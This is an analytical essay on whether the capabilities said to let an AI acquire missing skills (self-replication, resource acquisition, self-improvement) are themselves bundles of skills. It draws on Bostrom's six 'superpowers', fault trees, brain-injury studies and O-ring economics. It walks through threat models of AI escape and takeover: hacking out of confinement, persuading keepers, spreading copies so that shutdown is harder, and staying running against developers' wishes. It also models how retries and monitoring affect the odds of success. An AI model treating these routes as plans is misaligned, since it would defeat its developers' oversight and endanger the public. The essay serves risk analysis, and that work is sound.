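# Are the AI capabilities said to unlock all others themselves combinations of many skills?

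## Capabilities that would let an AI acquire the skills it lacks

A keystone capability is one that would let an AI system obtain the other skills it lacks. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI usually have one of three in mind: replication, resource acquisition or self-improvement. Today's AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, and the large plans that worry people most, such as a system escaping its developers' control and gaining power over human institutions, seem to need many skills at once. Sceptics point to these gaps in skill, and proponents of the keystone idea reply that the gaps won't last, because a system with one keystone capability could use it to acquire the other skills.

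That reply may be weak because running copies of oneself on other people's computers, earning money and doing AI research may each also require many skills at once. If so, an AI that lacks some of those skills couldn't use these capabilities to acquire them.

The idea of a "keystone" capability also goes by the names "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement". Some writers, following the philosopher David Chalmers, call such a capability "self-amplifying".

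### Uneven capability profiles

A system has an uneven, or jagged, capability profile when it is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, says in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence" a year later. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he contrasted it with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities mostly improve together from birth to adulthood. An employer can therefore use a person's good degree to judge how they might do at tasks no examiner set, but the same inference is much less reliable for an AI system.

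Anthropic's newest models illustrate both ends of the range. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* repeats Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder and directing more than 1,000 subordinate agents, wrote a working prototype operating system in eight days.

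Models' weaknesses are harder to describe than they used to be. Anthropic's system card, its published account of a model's test results, reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise on biological threats. The model relied on papers with only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

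*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar case. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had noticed none of them itself. He isn't sure how much of this was due to a weakness in the model and how much to his vague request. The case is still relevant to keystone capabilities, because an AI must notice that it lacks a skill before it can set out to acquire it.

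Some gaps are in much more basic skills. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. These results date from July 2026 and do not cover models released since, which matters because a weakness can shrink fast. For example, Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on a simulated test of controlling a two-armed robot, and its successor scored 64.9%.

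A capability profile describes AI at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the unevenness will last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk of October 2025, the policy researcher Toner gave several reasons to think it might. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much less easily on business strategy. Some jobs depend on context that nobody can paste into a model's input, such as which colleague can approve an exception to a rule. Some settings contain adversaries who are trying to make the system fail. Some work is physical or benefits from hands-on experience. Toner added that AI could still surpass people at most things in the long run, and disrupt a great deal before then, while remaining uneven along the way.

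A system that finds software flaws at the rate Anthropic reports is dangerous in that respect, even if it has poor taste in website design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface, and that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence. But the paper also warns against treating a strong reasoning score as proof of reliable planning, tool use or execution. A large plan needs all of these, so a system that lacks any one of them can't carry it out.

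*The Shape of AI* describes a medical example. Researchers used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies. It did about twelve work-years of reviewing in two days and was more accurate than the human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or email the studies' authors for unpublished data. This accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but it meant a human expert was still needed. Although the obstacle was a lack of access more than a lack of skill, it illustrates the weakest-link problem, in which a system's worst skill limits its performance on a task that needs several skills together.

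### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with certain capabilities could use them to acquire the skills it lacks. He observed that people tend to imagine an advanced AI as a clever nerd, good at logic but bad with people. He granted that this might fit a "seed AI" in its early stages. The term, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, means a system whose essential strength is improving its own intelligence. At that stage, such a system would be good at mathematics, programming and computer science research, but might have little social skill.

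Bostrom answered that the lopsidedness need not last. He distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can already do, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after developing further abilities. Given sufficient skill at amplifying intelligence, he wrote, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". The system could build new mental modules as it needed them, for empathy or political judgment as well as for engineering. Much depends on how much skill is sufficient, which the chapter does not quantify.

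Bostrom then listed six tasks that would matter strategically. A system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower.

| Superpower | Skills it covers | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
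| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, persuasion | Recruiting human support, swaying states and organizations, talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computing power, money or infrastructure, breaking out of confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and ways to develop them | Creating military force or surveillance, colonizing space |
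| Economic productivity | Skills for intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

"Super" is a demanding and relative term here. To have the superpower of strategizing, social manipulation or hacking, a system must be highly skilled compared with the rivals, targets or security experts it faces. For the other three superpowers, Bostrom required the system to far exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. He concluded that at most one agent at a time can have a given superpower. No present system comes near that standard in AI research, so the chapter alone doesn't show what an AI that is merely very good at AI research, and has serious gaps in its skills, could do for itself.

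Intelligence amplification is the most direct route from one superpower to the rest, but Bostrom allowed others. A system with the strategizing superpower might arrange to become the project on which human researchers concentrate their efforts, and strategizing together with social manipulation might also be enough to obtain the full set. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, added that a system could raise funds through hacking or economic productivity, then use the money and ordinary human persuasiveness to get AI researchers to help it. The commenter thought basic human-level strategy would be enough for all of this, but this route already combines two or three skills.

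Bostrom himself wrote that building a machine with any one of the superpowers looks "AI-complete", or as hard as building one with general human-level intelligence. He thought it conceivable that a specialized engineering AI could have only the technology research superpower, but noted that such a system might also need to interpret what its users want, predict how a design behaves in practice, cope with unexpected faults and procure materials. He left it unclear whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without the others.

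If each superpower is AI-complete, a system would acquire its first one at about the time it became generally capable. The keystone would then arrive along with most of the other skills instead of producing them. This wouldn't reassure anyone worried about such a system, but it would mean that something other than the keystone had closed the gaps in its skills.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published an older argument that avoids this difficulty by assuming a machine that already has every intellectual skill. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The seed AI argument is bolder because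 it begins with a system that lacks some skills.

People still make the bolder argument. Toner called its current form a "canonical anti-jagged view". It holds that AI may be bad at some things, but only until it can automate AI research, after which it will do the research that makes it good at them. She neither accepted the argument nor called it obviously wrong.

### Replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement

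Replication means that an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running without its developers' help. More copies could do more work, including work on whatever the original was bad at, and it would be harder to shut them all down.

Resource acquisition means obtaining money, computing power or human help. With enough of these, an AI system could pay people to do what it does badly, or pay for training that would fix the weakness.

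Self-improvement means that a system does the research that makes it or a successor more capable. It is the same idea as seed AI, and it is the only one of the three capabilities that would produce missing skills directly.

Self-improvement, resource acquisition and replication don't match the rows of Bostrom's table one to one. Self-improvement corresponds to intelligence amplification, but resource acquisition draws on at least three rows: social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity. Replication has no row. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system spreads over the internet only after it persuades its keepers to connect it or hacks its way out.

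### The objection

A component skill, such as planning or persuasion, is one that a larger capability needs in order to work.

1. Each keystone capability needs several component skills.
2. An AI system with an uneven capability profile will probably lack at least one of them.
3. Without that component skill, the keystone capability does not work.
4. So the keystone capability moves the weakest-link problem and does not remove it.

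The numbered objection is about whether a system with gaps in its skills could make a large gain in intelligence in the first place. A better-known complaint about Bostrom's chapter comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The numbered objection does not depend on whether he is right.

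Premise 1 sounds nearly trivial, which is a problem because anyone can divide any capability into small enough parts, even one that everybody treats as a single skill. The section "What makes a capability one skill or many" looks for a non-arbitrary way to count skills. The sections on replication, on acquiring money, computing power and human help, and on self-improvement then examine what each candidate capability requires.

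Whether the "probably" in premise 2 is justified depends largely on how a system's weaknesses are distributed. If they are scattered at random, a long list of component skills will very likely include one of them. If the skills that a keystone needs tend to improve together, a system could have every skill on even a long list. "Whether AI skills rise together or separately" covers the measurements. It also matters how good a system must be at each component skill for a given aim. In a takeover scenario of Yudkowsky's that Bostrom retold, technology research must be superhuman, but planning and persuasion need only reach a level that people show every day, so a system that is mediocre at persuasion could still be good enough at it.

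Premise 3 assumes that nothing else can stand in for the missing skill, but people, companies and existing software often can, by performing functions for the system. This is called environmental support. Bostrom's seed AI depends at first on human programmers who do most of the work. Mollick had Fable 5.2 plan a small business that would need only twenty minutes of his time a month. He stopped the experiment before launch, so nobody knows whether the model could have run the business alone, but he suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make it a real attempt. "How far one weak skill limits the whole" tests premise 3 by examining when one weak part stops everything and when it only makes things slower or more expensive.

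Statement 4 follows from the other three, but the problem may have become smaller as well as moved. Suppose that a takeover needs twelve skills at a high level and self-improvement needs four. A system with only those four could not carry out a takeover directly, but it might be able to acquire the other eight through self-improvement, even though self-improvement is itself a combination of skills. The objection is therefore strongest if a keystone requires about as many skills, at about as high a level, as the plan it is supposed to unlock. The three sections on the candidates also bear on that comparison. The usual candidates may also be the wrong ones, and a more basic capability may underlie them. "Learning and planning as more basic candidates" covers that possibility, and the conclusion returns to statement 4 with the evidence on all the candidates.

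## What makes a capability one skill or many

The objection needs a way of counting skills, because a task that can be divided into many parts may still be manageable. Cooking supper for five people involves choosing dishes, shopping, chopping, frying, tasting and getting everything hot at the same time, and chopping alone could be divided into gripping, aiming and cutting. Most adults can still cook supper. If premise 1 of the objection means only that "replication" or "self-improvement" can be divided into a long list of skills, it gives no reason to expect an AI system to fail, since the same is true of cooking supper. The objection needs parts that can be missing separately, so that a system could have all the others and still fail for lack of one.

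### Steps, faculties and test scores

People who say that a capability "is really many skills" may mean that the task has many steps, or that the system uses many distinct faculties (basic mental powers) to do it. Or they may mean that the capability draws on abilities whose test scores vary independently, so that a high score on one is a poor guide to the score on another.

A long list of steps is weak evidence for premise 1. Someone who can chop an onion can almost certainly chop a carrot, so a recipe that includes both tasks has two steps but hardly requires two skills.

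Faculties look more promising, because the people who proposed them were trying to find the mind's real parts. Philosophers since Aristotle have listed faculties such as memory, imagination and judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on modularity explains that these lists were always much shorter than the list of things people can do. Nobody proposed separate faculties for playing chess and booking flights online, for example. A faculty had to be fundamental, so a capacity that a combination of other capacities could explain usually did not qualify. By that standard all three of the usual keystones are composite, but so are most useful abilities, and people still have them. A tennis stroke is one example. The encyclopedia's entry on cognitive ontology, the study of what the basic kinds of mental process are, repeats two neuroscientists' remark that the brain has no "tennis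 forehand area".

Faculties are also hard to count. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) describes a circular problem that researchers face. To decide whether two tasks use the same capacity, they often check whether both tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain. But to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, they must know which differences matter and where each mechanism ends, and that requires some idea of how the tasks use capacities. Researchers who looked inside an AI model for its "persuasion part" would probably have the same problem.

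*The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, a post on The Brains Blog, takes a less strict view, in which the way we divide things into kinds depends on our purpose. We can treat bird wings and airplane wings as one kind for some purposes, and as two if we want to know how bird wings evolved. For the objection, the relevant purpose is finding out what a system could lack while having everything else.

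Test scores come closer to this, because they can show a system doing well at one skill and badly at another. But the number of skills depends on which catalogue the tester uses. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several. Frameworks from psychology have about ten to twenty broad categories. An American database of occupations has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. The same AI system might do passably in all of ten broad categories but will almost certainly be poor at something on a list of 14,000. So premise 2, that a system with an uneven profile will probably lack a skill it needs, can look stronger or weaker depending only on the catalogue.

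Morris and colleagues think that complex catastrophic actions rarely depend on one narrow skill and usually require reasoning, coding and knowledge of the subject together. This agrees with premise 1, but the paper does not test which of these a system could lack while having the others.

### What goes missing when people cannot cook

Brain injuries are better evidence, because they can take away one part of an ability and leave the others. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed a large part of his sister's right frontal lobe. A year later she set out to make a simple supper for one guest and four relatives. When the time came, she had all the food and one or two things were on the stove, but the salad was not ready and she had not started the meat.

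Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues (2014) retell this in *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* as the classic illustration of how cooking draws on executive functions, the mental processes people use to set goals, plan and keep track of what they are doing. They had 22 people with brain injuries and 22 healthy people make breakfast in a computer simulation. Participants had to cook five foods, with cooking times ranging from two minutes for toast to five and a half for eggs, and have them all ready at the same time while also setting places at a virtual table.

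All of the patients had cooked before, and earlier studies had found that knowledge of cooking usually survives a brain injury. Yet as a group the patients cooked foods for the wrong length of time, finished them further apart than healthy participants did, and made more mistakes in the order of starting them. In the hardest version, four patients left out one food, which no healthy participant did. On any one measure, at most a third of the patients fell outside the healthy range. Still, it seems that a person can know how to cook every dish and be unable to get them ready together. Coordinating the dishes therefore seems to be a separate skill, which a dish-by-dish list could easily leave out.

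Tests of separate skills can also miss difficulty in combining them. *The cooking task* (Doherty, Barker and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which people with head injuries matched healthy people on standard tests but were worse at cooking a meal. Tanguay and colleagues found that even a simulation of the whole task was a poor substitute for the real one. For 16 of their patients, the correlation between the simulation score and how independently they cooked actual meals was close to zero (−0.075). Sixteen people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But inferring from separate AI test scores that a system could combine the skills relies on the kind of inference that failed in these studies.

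Doherty and colleagues also tested 46 healthy adults on a cooking simulation with several levels of difficulty, and the abilities that mattered for success changed with the level. A task therefore doesn't have one fixed list of component skills. An easy version of a keystone capability may need different skills from a hard one, so a list of those skills means little without a stated level of performance.

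### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an outcome into parts that are all necessary (AND) or that can replace one another (OR). Engineers usually put a failure at the top and work down to the components that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) credits the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the leading guide to the method, which it issued in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The method also works with a success at the top, and the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for replication, uses a modified version in this way. Here is a small invented tree for a dinner:

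- Dinner is on the table at seven. This needs all three of the following (AND):
  - The ingredients are in the kitchen. Either of these will do (OR):
    - The cook goes shopping.
    - A shop delivers them.
  - The cook prepares each dish properly.
  - The dishes are ready together. Either of these will do (OR):
    - The cook keeps track of the time.
    - The cook sets a phone timer for each dish.

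The top of the tree is a conjunction, which holds only if all its parts hold. The bottom has five items, but no dinner needs more than three of them, and four combinations work. All four include preparing the dishes properly, so a cook who can't do that can't serve dinner, while one with a poor sense of time can still manage with the help of the phone. Premise 1 may therefore be right about how many skills appear in a keystone's tree but overstate how many a system must have.

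A fault tree depends on the judgment of the person who draws it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with different versions of a tree for the event "a car fails to start". People thought a branch was more important when it was presented as two branches, and they were quite insensitive to omissions. Both results matter for arguments about keystones. A sceptic can make AI research look harder just by dividing it into nine requirements, while a proponent who writes only "self-improvement" can leave out requirements that readers then don't miss.

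Vague labels cause a different problem, because they don't identify what went wrong. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* tells engineers to specify which piece of equipment has failed and how. "The system lacks judgment" breaks this rule. It also invites a complaint like the old one about faculty psychology, that explaining someone's reasoning by a "faculty of reason" only redescribes it. "The system relies on papers with only shallow relevance", one of the faults Anthropic reported in its newest model, is specific enough to test.

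### Environmental support

The shop's delivery and the phone timer are forms of environmental support, which rehabilitation staff deliberately give brain-injured patients. In the programme Tanguay and colleagues studied, staff recommendations could include timers, alarms, simpler recipes and adapted kitchen tools.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities. An agent has a narrow ability because of its internal make-up alone, and a wide ability because of its make-up and surroundings together. A patient who can make dinner with timers has the wide ability to make dinner but may lack the narrow one. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu give the surroundings a still larger role, arguing that scientists should consider an organism's ongoing interaction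 with its environment when deciding how to divide up cognition.

It is often unclear whether a claim about an AI ability refers to the model alone or to the model with its tools and surroundings. Morris and colleagues note that a tester can measure a model by itself or the whole system, including tools such as search engines and calculators, and that the tools could change performance substantially. What a system could actually do depends on the model together with its tools and surroundings, so a measured ability holds only as long as those surroundings stay the same. An AI system that relies on its developer's computers and engineers could lose an ability by leaving them, even if the model doesn't change.

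The same encyclopedia article describes a tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she is not in a position to serve now. The model that could not open supplementary files for the Cochrane reviews was in a similar situation. A list of an AI system's weaknesses should separate missing skills from missing access, which someone with the right password can fix quickly.

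Support usually lowers the level of skill a task requires, or swaps one skill for an easier one. It seldom removes a requirement altogether. A cook with a phone timer must still remember to set it and respond when it rings, and a shop delivers only to a customer who can pay.

### Planning, reliability and judgment

Lists of what a keystone needs often put planning, reliability and judgment next to cyber skill and persuasion, but it isn't obvious that all five belong on the same list. Cyber skill and persuasion have their own subject matter, while planning, reliability and judgment can apply to any subject. A system might plan a fundraising campaign or a software project, and do either reliably or unreliably, with good or bad judgment.

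Reliability mostly doesn't count as a separate skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task whenever it "tried". The philosopher Romy Jaster gives a similar account of abilities in general. Roughly, someone can do a thing if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to do it. This fits ordinary cases, since a good golfer who misses an easy putt can still putt, and rolling a six once doesn't show an ability to roll sixes. On both accounts, reliability is already part of having any ability, so a list that names it separately counts it twice.

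The success rate that counts as "high enough" depends on the aim. A system that succeeds once in fifty attempts is useless for a plan that allows one attempt, but may be good enough for a plan that allows hundreds. The required level also depends on the circumstances in which the system must succeed. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, distinguishes an ability that is general because someone has it even without an opportunity to use it from one that is general because it covers a wide range of circumstances. An AI system could do well on tidy test problems but lack the ability outside that narrow range. So the required level of a skill has to specify how often the system must succeed and in what conditions.

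Noticing one's own mistakes, which people group under reliability, does look like a separate part of it. The model that built Mollick's literature website failed to do this.

Judgment is harder to classify as one skill or many. Descartes denied that there was a faculty of judgment, because he thought judgments came from the will and the intellect working together. In a much older view, one power of judgment works on every subject, from music to geology. Around the end of the eighteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall proposed instead that faculties divide by subject, with one for music and another for mathematics.

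If an AI system has a single power of judgment, a defect in it will harm everything the system does, including every keystone, and a developer might be able to fix it everywhere at once. If judgment comes separately with each subject, good judgment about code is part of being good at programming, and "judgment" should not be a separate item on the list. Anthropic's newest model is excellent at finding software flaws but showed poor judgment about biology papers, which suggests that judgment varies by subject. This evidence is thin, because rediscovering a known flaw has a clear right answer and may not take much judgment.

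Some planning is also part of every skill. The philosopher Ellen Fridland argues that skills differ from other abilities in involving "strategic control", meaning that skilled people adjust what they intend to do to suit their overall goals. A skilled persuader, for example, changes approach when the listener gets annoyed. But the brain-injured cooks had trouble with another kind of planning, the coordination of several activities that a person may know how to do one by one. A large plan that uses cyber skill, persuasion and research needs a lot of this coordination, and having all three skills doesn't guarantee the ability to do it.

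The five-item list then shrinks to cyber skill, persuasion, coordination across tasks and perhaps noticing one's own mistakes, each at some required level. The shorter list slightly strengthens the case for keystone capabilities, because a system has fewer separate ways to fall short. It also strengthens the sceptic's case, because a generally unreliable system falls short in every skill at once.

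### When a keystone made of many skills still helps

The number of skills in a keystone matters less than the levels it demands. For each skill i, let gᵢ be the level that the final aim requires, kᵢ the level that the keystone requires and sᵢ the level that the system has now. A skill is missing, as far as the final aim is concerned, if sᵢ is below gᵢ. The keystone can close that gap on two conditions:

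1. The system meets every one of the keystone's requirements, so that sᵢ is at least kᵢ for all the skills.
2. Using the keystone can raise each missing skill to gᵢ.

The keystone must therefore require less of the missing skill than the final aim does. The system's level in that skill is below gᵢ and at or above kᵢ, so kᵢ must be lower than gᵢ. If kᵢ were at least as high as gᵢ, a system too weak in that skill to achieve the aim would also be too weak to achieve the keystone, so the same weakest link would block both.

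The following example uses five skills, with invented scores from 0 to 10. Research taste means judgment about which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Skill | System now (sᵢ) | Final aim (gᵢ) | Keystone A (kᵢ) | Keystone B (kᵢ) | Keystone C (kᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Research taste | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Cyber skill | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
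| Persuasion | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Coordination | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system has every skill at the level the final aim requires except persuasion, which is at level 3 and needs to be at 8. Keystone A requires all five skills, so premise 1 is true of it, but it requires persuasion only at level 2. The system meets this requirement and all the others. If it can use keystone A to raise its persuasion to 8, the keystone has reduced the level of persuasion the system needs at the start from 8 to 2.

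Keystone B requires less programming and research taste than A, but it doesn't help this system because it requires persuasion at 8, and persuasion is the skill the system lacks. Keystone C requires little persuasion, but it requires research taste at 8, and the system has 6. The final aim requires research taste at only 3, so going through C adds an obstacle that the direct route doesn't have.

Keystone A also reveals an ambiguity in premise 2 of the objection, that an uneven system will probably "lack" a component skill. This system is persuasive enough for keystone A but not for the aim. A sceptic who observes that AI systems are too weak at some skill to carry out a takeover has shown that sᵢ is below gᵢ. To show that a keystone is out of reach, the sceptic must show that sᵢ is below kᵢ for at least one skill, which may be much harder.

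The proponent has to defend the second condition, that using the keystone would raise the missing skill far enough. If keystone A raises persuasion from 3 to 6, the system still can't achieve its aim. A level of 6 might be enough for some other keystone, such as recruiting human helpers who are better at persuasion, so the system could conceivably achieve the aim in stages, but each stage has its own requirements. And if the keystone works by training, an AI system doing its own research might have the same difficulty Toner described for developers with skills where a computer can't check the answer.

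Each row covers one skill, and scores only need to be comparable within a row, so a 7 in persuasion doesn't have to be "as good as" a 7 in programming. Fixed thresholds are a simplification, because strength in one skill can sometimes make up for weakness in another. The required scores also depend on the support a system gets from its environment. A keystone might require persuasion at 8 from a system working alone but only at 4 from one with a cooperative human partner, and that partner might also lower the scores the final aim requires. A fair comparison assumes the same support in both columns, unless there is reason to expect the support to change between the keystone and the final aim.

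Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain uneven, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might "bootstrap its own learning" and so remove its deficits. Bostrom similarly made the other superpowers depend on "sufficient" skill at amplifying intelligence. Neither gives the kᵢ values, the levels of each skill that the keystone requires. Bostrom's remark that each superpower looks "AI-complete" amounts to a guess that nearly every kᵢ is close to the human level. If he was right, a system with the keystone could still go from human-level to superhuman persuasion. It could not use the keystone to repair a skill far below the human level, because a system with such a gap would not yet have the keystone.

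## How far one weak skill limits the whole

Premise 3 of the objection is that a keystone capability doesn't work without every one of its component skills. In practice, a system seldom lacks a skill altogether. It persuades only some people, or finishes only some projects. So whether the premise holds depends on how much a low success rate at one skill lowers the success rate of the whole capability.

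### Five skills at 90%

Suppose a keystone capability needs five skills, and the system performs each of them well enough 90% of the time. If the skills fail independently, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The system then fails in about two in five attempts, even though each skill looks dependable on its own.

That multiplication assumes independence. Without it, the five success rates fix only a range. Each skill spoils 10% of attempts. If no two skills ever fail in the same attempt, they spoil 50% between them and the whole works half the time. If all five always fail together, they spoil only 10% and the whole works 90% of the time. For n skills with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

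max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

A system that scores 90% on each of five skills could therefore succeed anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time on a task that needs all five. The actual rate depends on how the skills are correlated, which the next section discusses.

If the success rate of one of the five skills drops to 30%, the whole can't succeed more often than that, however good the other four skills are and however the failures overlap. If the failures are independent and the other four skills stay as they were, the whole succeeds about 20% of the time. So the objection is right that a weak skill limits the whole, but the limit is that skill's success rate, not zero.

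### Trying again, or trying another way

In a fault tree, an alternative route or a second attempt is an OR, and the system fails only if every option fails. If each route works with probability 0.59, two independent routes both fail 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), so at least one works with probability 0.83. With three, that probability rises to 0.93, higher than the success rate of any single skill in the example.

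Alternative routes help much less if they share the weak skill. Suppose two routes each need four skills that succeed 90% of the time, plus the same weak skill, which succeeds 30% of the time. Treating the routes as independent gives a 35% chance that at least one works. If the weak skill succeeds or fails for both routes at once, the chance is only 26%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 30%.

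Repeated attempts by AI systems often share their weak points in this way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If "mixed" means half the time, GPT-5 succeeds in 50% of single attempts, and three tries would raise that to 88% if they were independent. But retries don't help on the tasks it always fails, so the real figure would be about 63%. Other models show the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

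A system also needs a chance to retry. A company that notices an attempted intrusion can close the gap and look for other traces of the intruder, and someone who recognizes a fraudulent message may warn colleagues. Other failures can't be undone even if nobody notices them, such as when the system loses all its money.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole plan. With unlimited independent tries, the chance of eventual success is

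p / (p + (1 − p)c)

A system that succeeds in 59% of attempts eventually succeeds with probability 0.94 if one failure in ten is fatal to the plan, 0.74 if half are, and 0.59 if all are. The share of failures that are fatal matters far more for a poor performer. A system that succeeds once in fifty attempts eventually succeeds with probability 0.67 if one failure in a hundred is fatal, but only 0.17 if one in ten is. So whether a weak skill stops a keystone can depend more on how closely people are watching than on how weak the skill is.

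Most tests reveal little about how far one weak skill limits the whole. METR acknowledges, in a passage that appears in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. A computer also scores the results, whereas an AI system working alone would have to notice that it had failed before it could try again.

### When strength elsewhere makes up for a weakness

Economists have several rules for combining the parts of a job. The strictest is the minimum rule, under which the whole is only as good as its worst part, so improving any other part does not improve the whole.

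Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the product's value that remains after the worker has done that task, and output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. A firm can't replace one careful worker with two careless ones. Improving any task helps, but a weak task reduces output most when the others are strong. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* includes cooking from a recipe and drumming among its examples of such work, where getting most of it right isn't good enough.

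The third rule allows partial substitution. For n equally important parts with levels q₁ to qₙ, output is

Q = [(q₁^ρ + … + qₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one part can make up for less of another. As σ approaches zero the formula turns into the minimum rule, and as σ grows very large it turns into a plain average. Here is what the rules give for a system with four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.3:

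| Rule | As it stands | Four strong skills made perfect | Weak skill raised to 0.9 | Weak skill absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| O-ring (multiplication) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Partial substitution, σ = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Partial substitution, σ = 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The O-ring row gives chances of success and the substitution rows give levels of output, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. When σ is 1 or below, a missing skill reduces output to zero, so premise 3 is true. But a skill that is merely poor reduces output much less at σ = 0.5 than under the minimum rule. When σ is 2, even a missing skill leaves more than half the output, so premise 3 is false.

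No single σ suits every keystone. A system that can't get past a login page can't make up for it by writing better emails, because nobody will receive them. But a system that chooses experiments badly might make up for it by running many more, if it has the computing power.

Economists who study AI mostly put σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, define weak links by this condition and build a model of economic growth on it. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for 2% of spending raises total output by only about 2%, because everything else still limits output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak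 links.

How long that takes is in dispute. *Past Automation and Future AI* forecasts output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Even in the fastest scenario in the same work, growth reaches only 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. A slow arrival of the last few skills would support scepticism about keystones. But these models describe an economy in which partial results still have value, whereas an AI system trying to keep itself running after its developers want it off may gain nothing from partial success.

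People can also make up for a machine's weak skill. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), task qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. An AI system with a cooperative human partner might gain in the same way, since the partner could concentrate on the one thing the system does badly. But a system acting against the wishes of everyone around it would first have to find such a partner.

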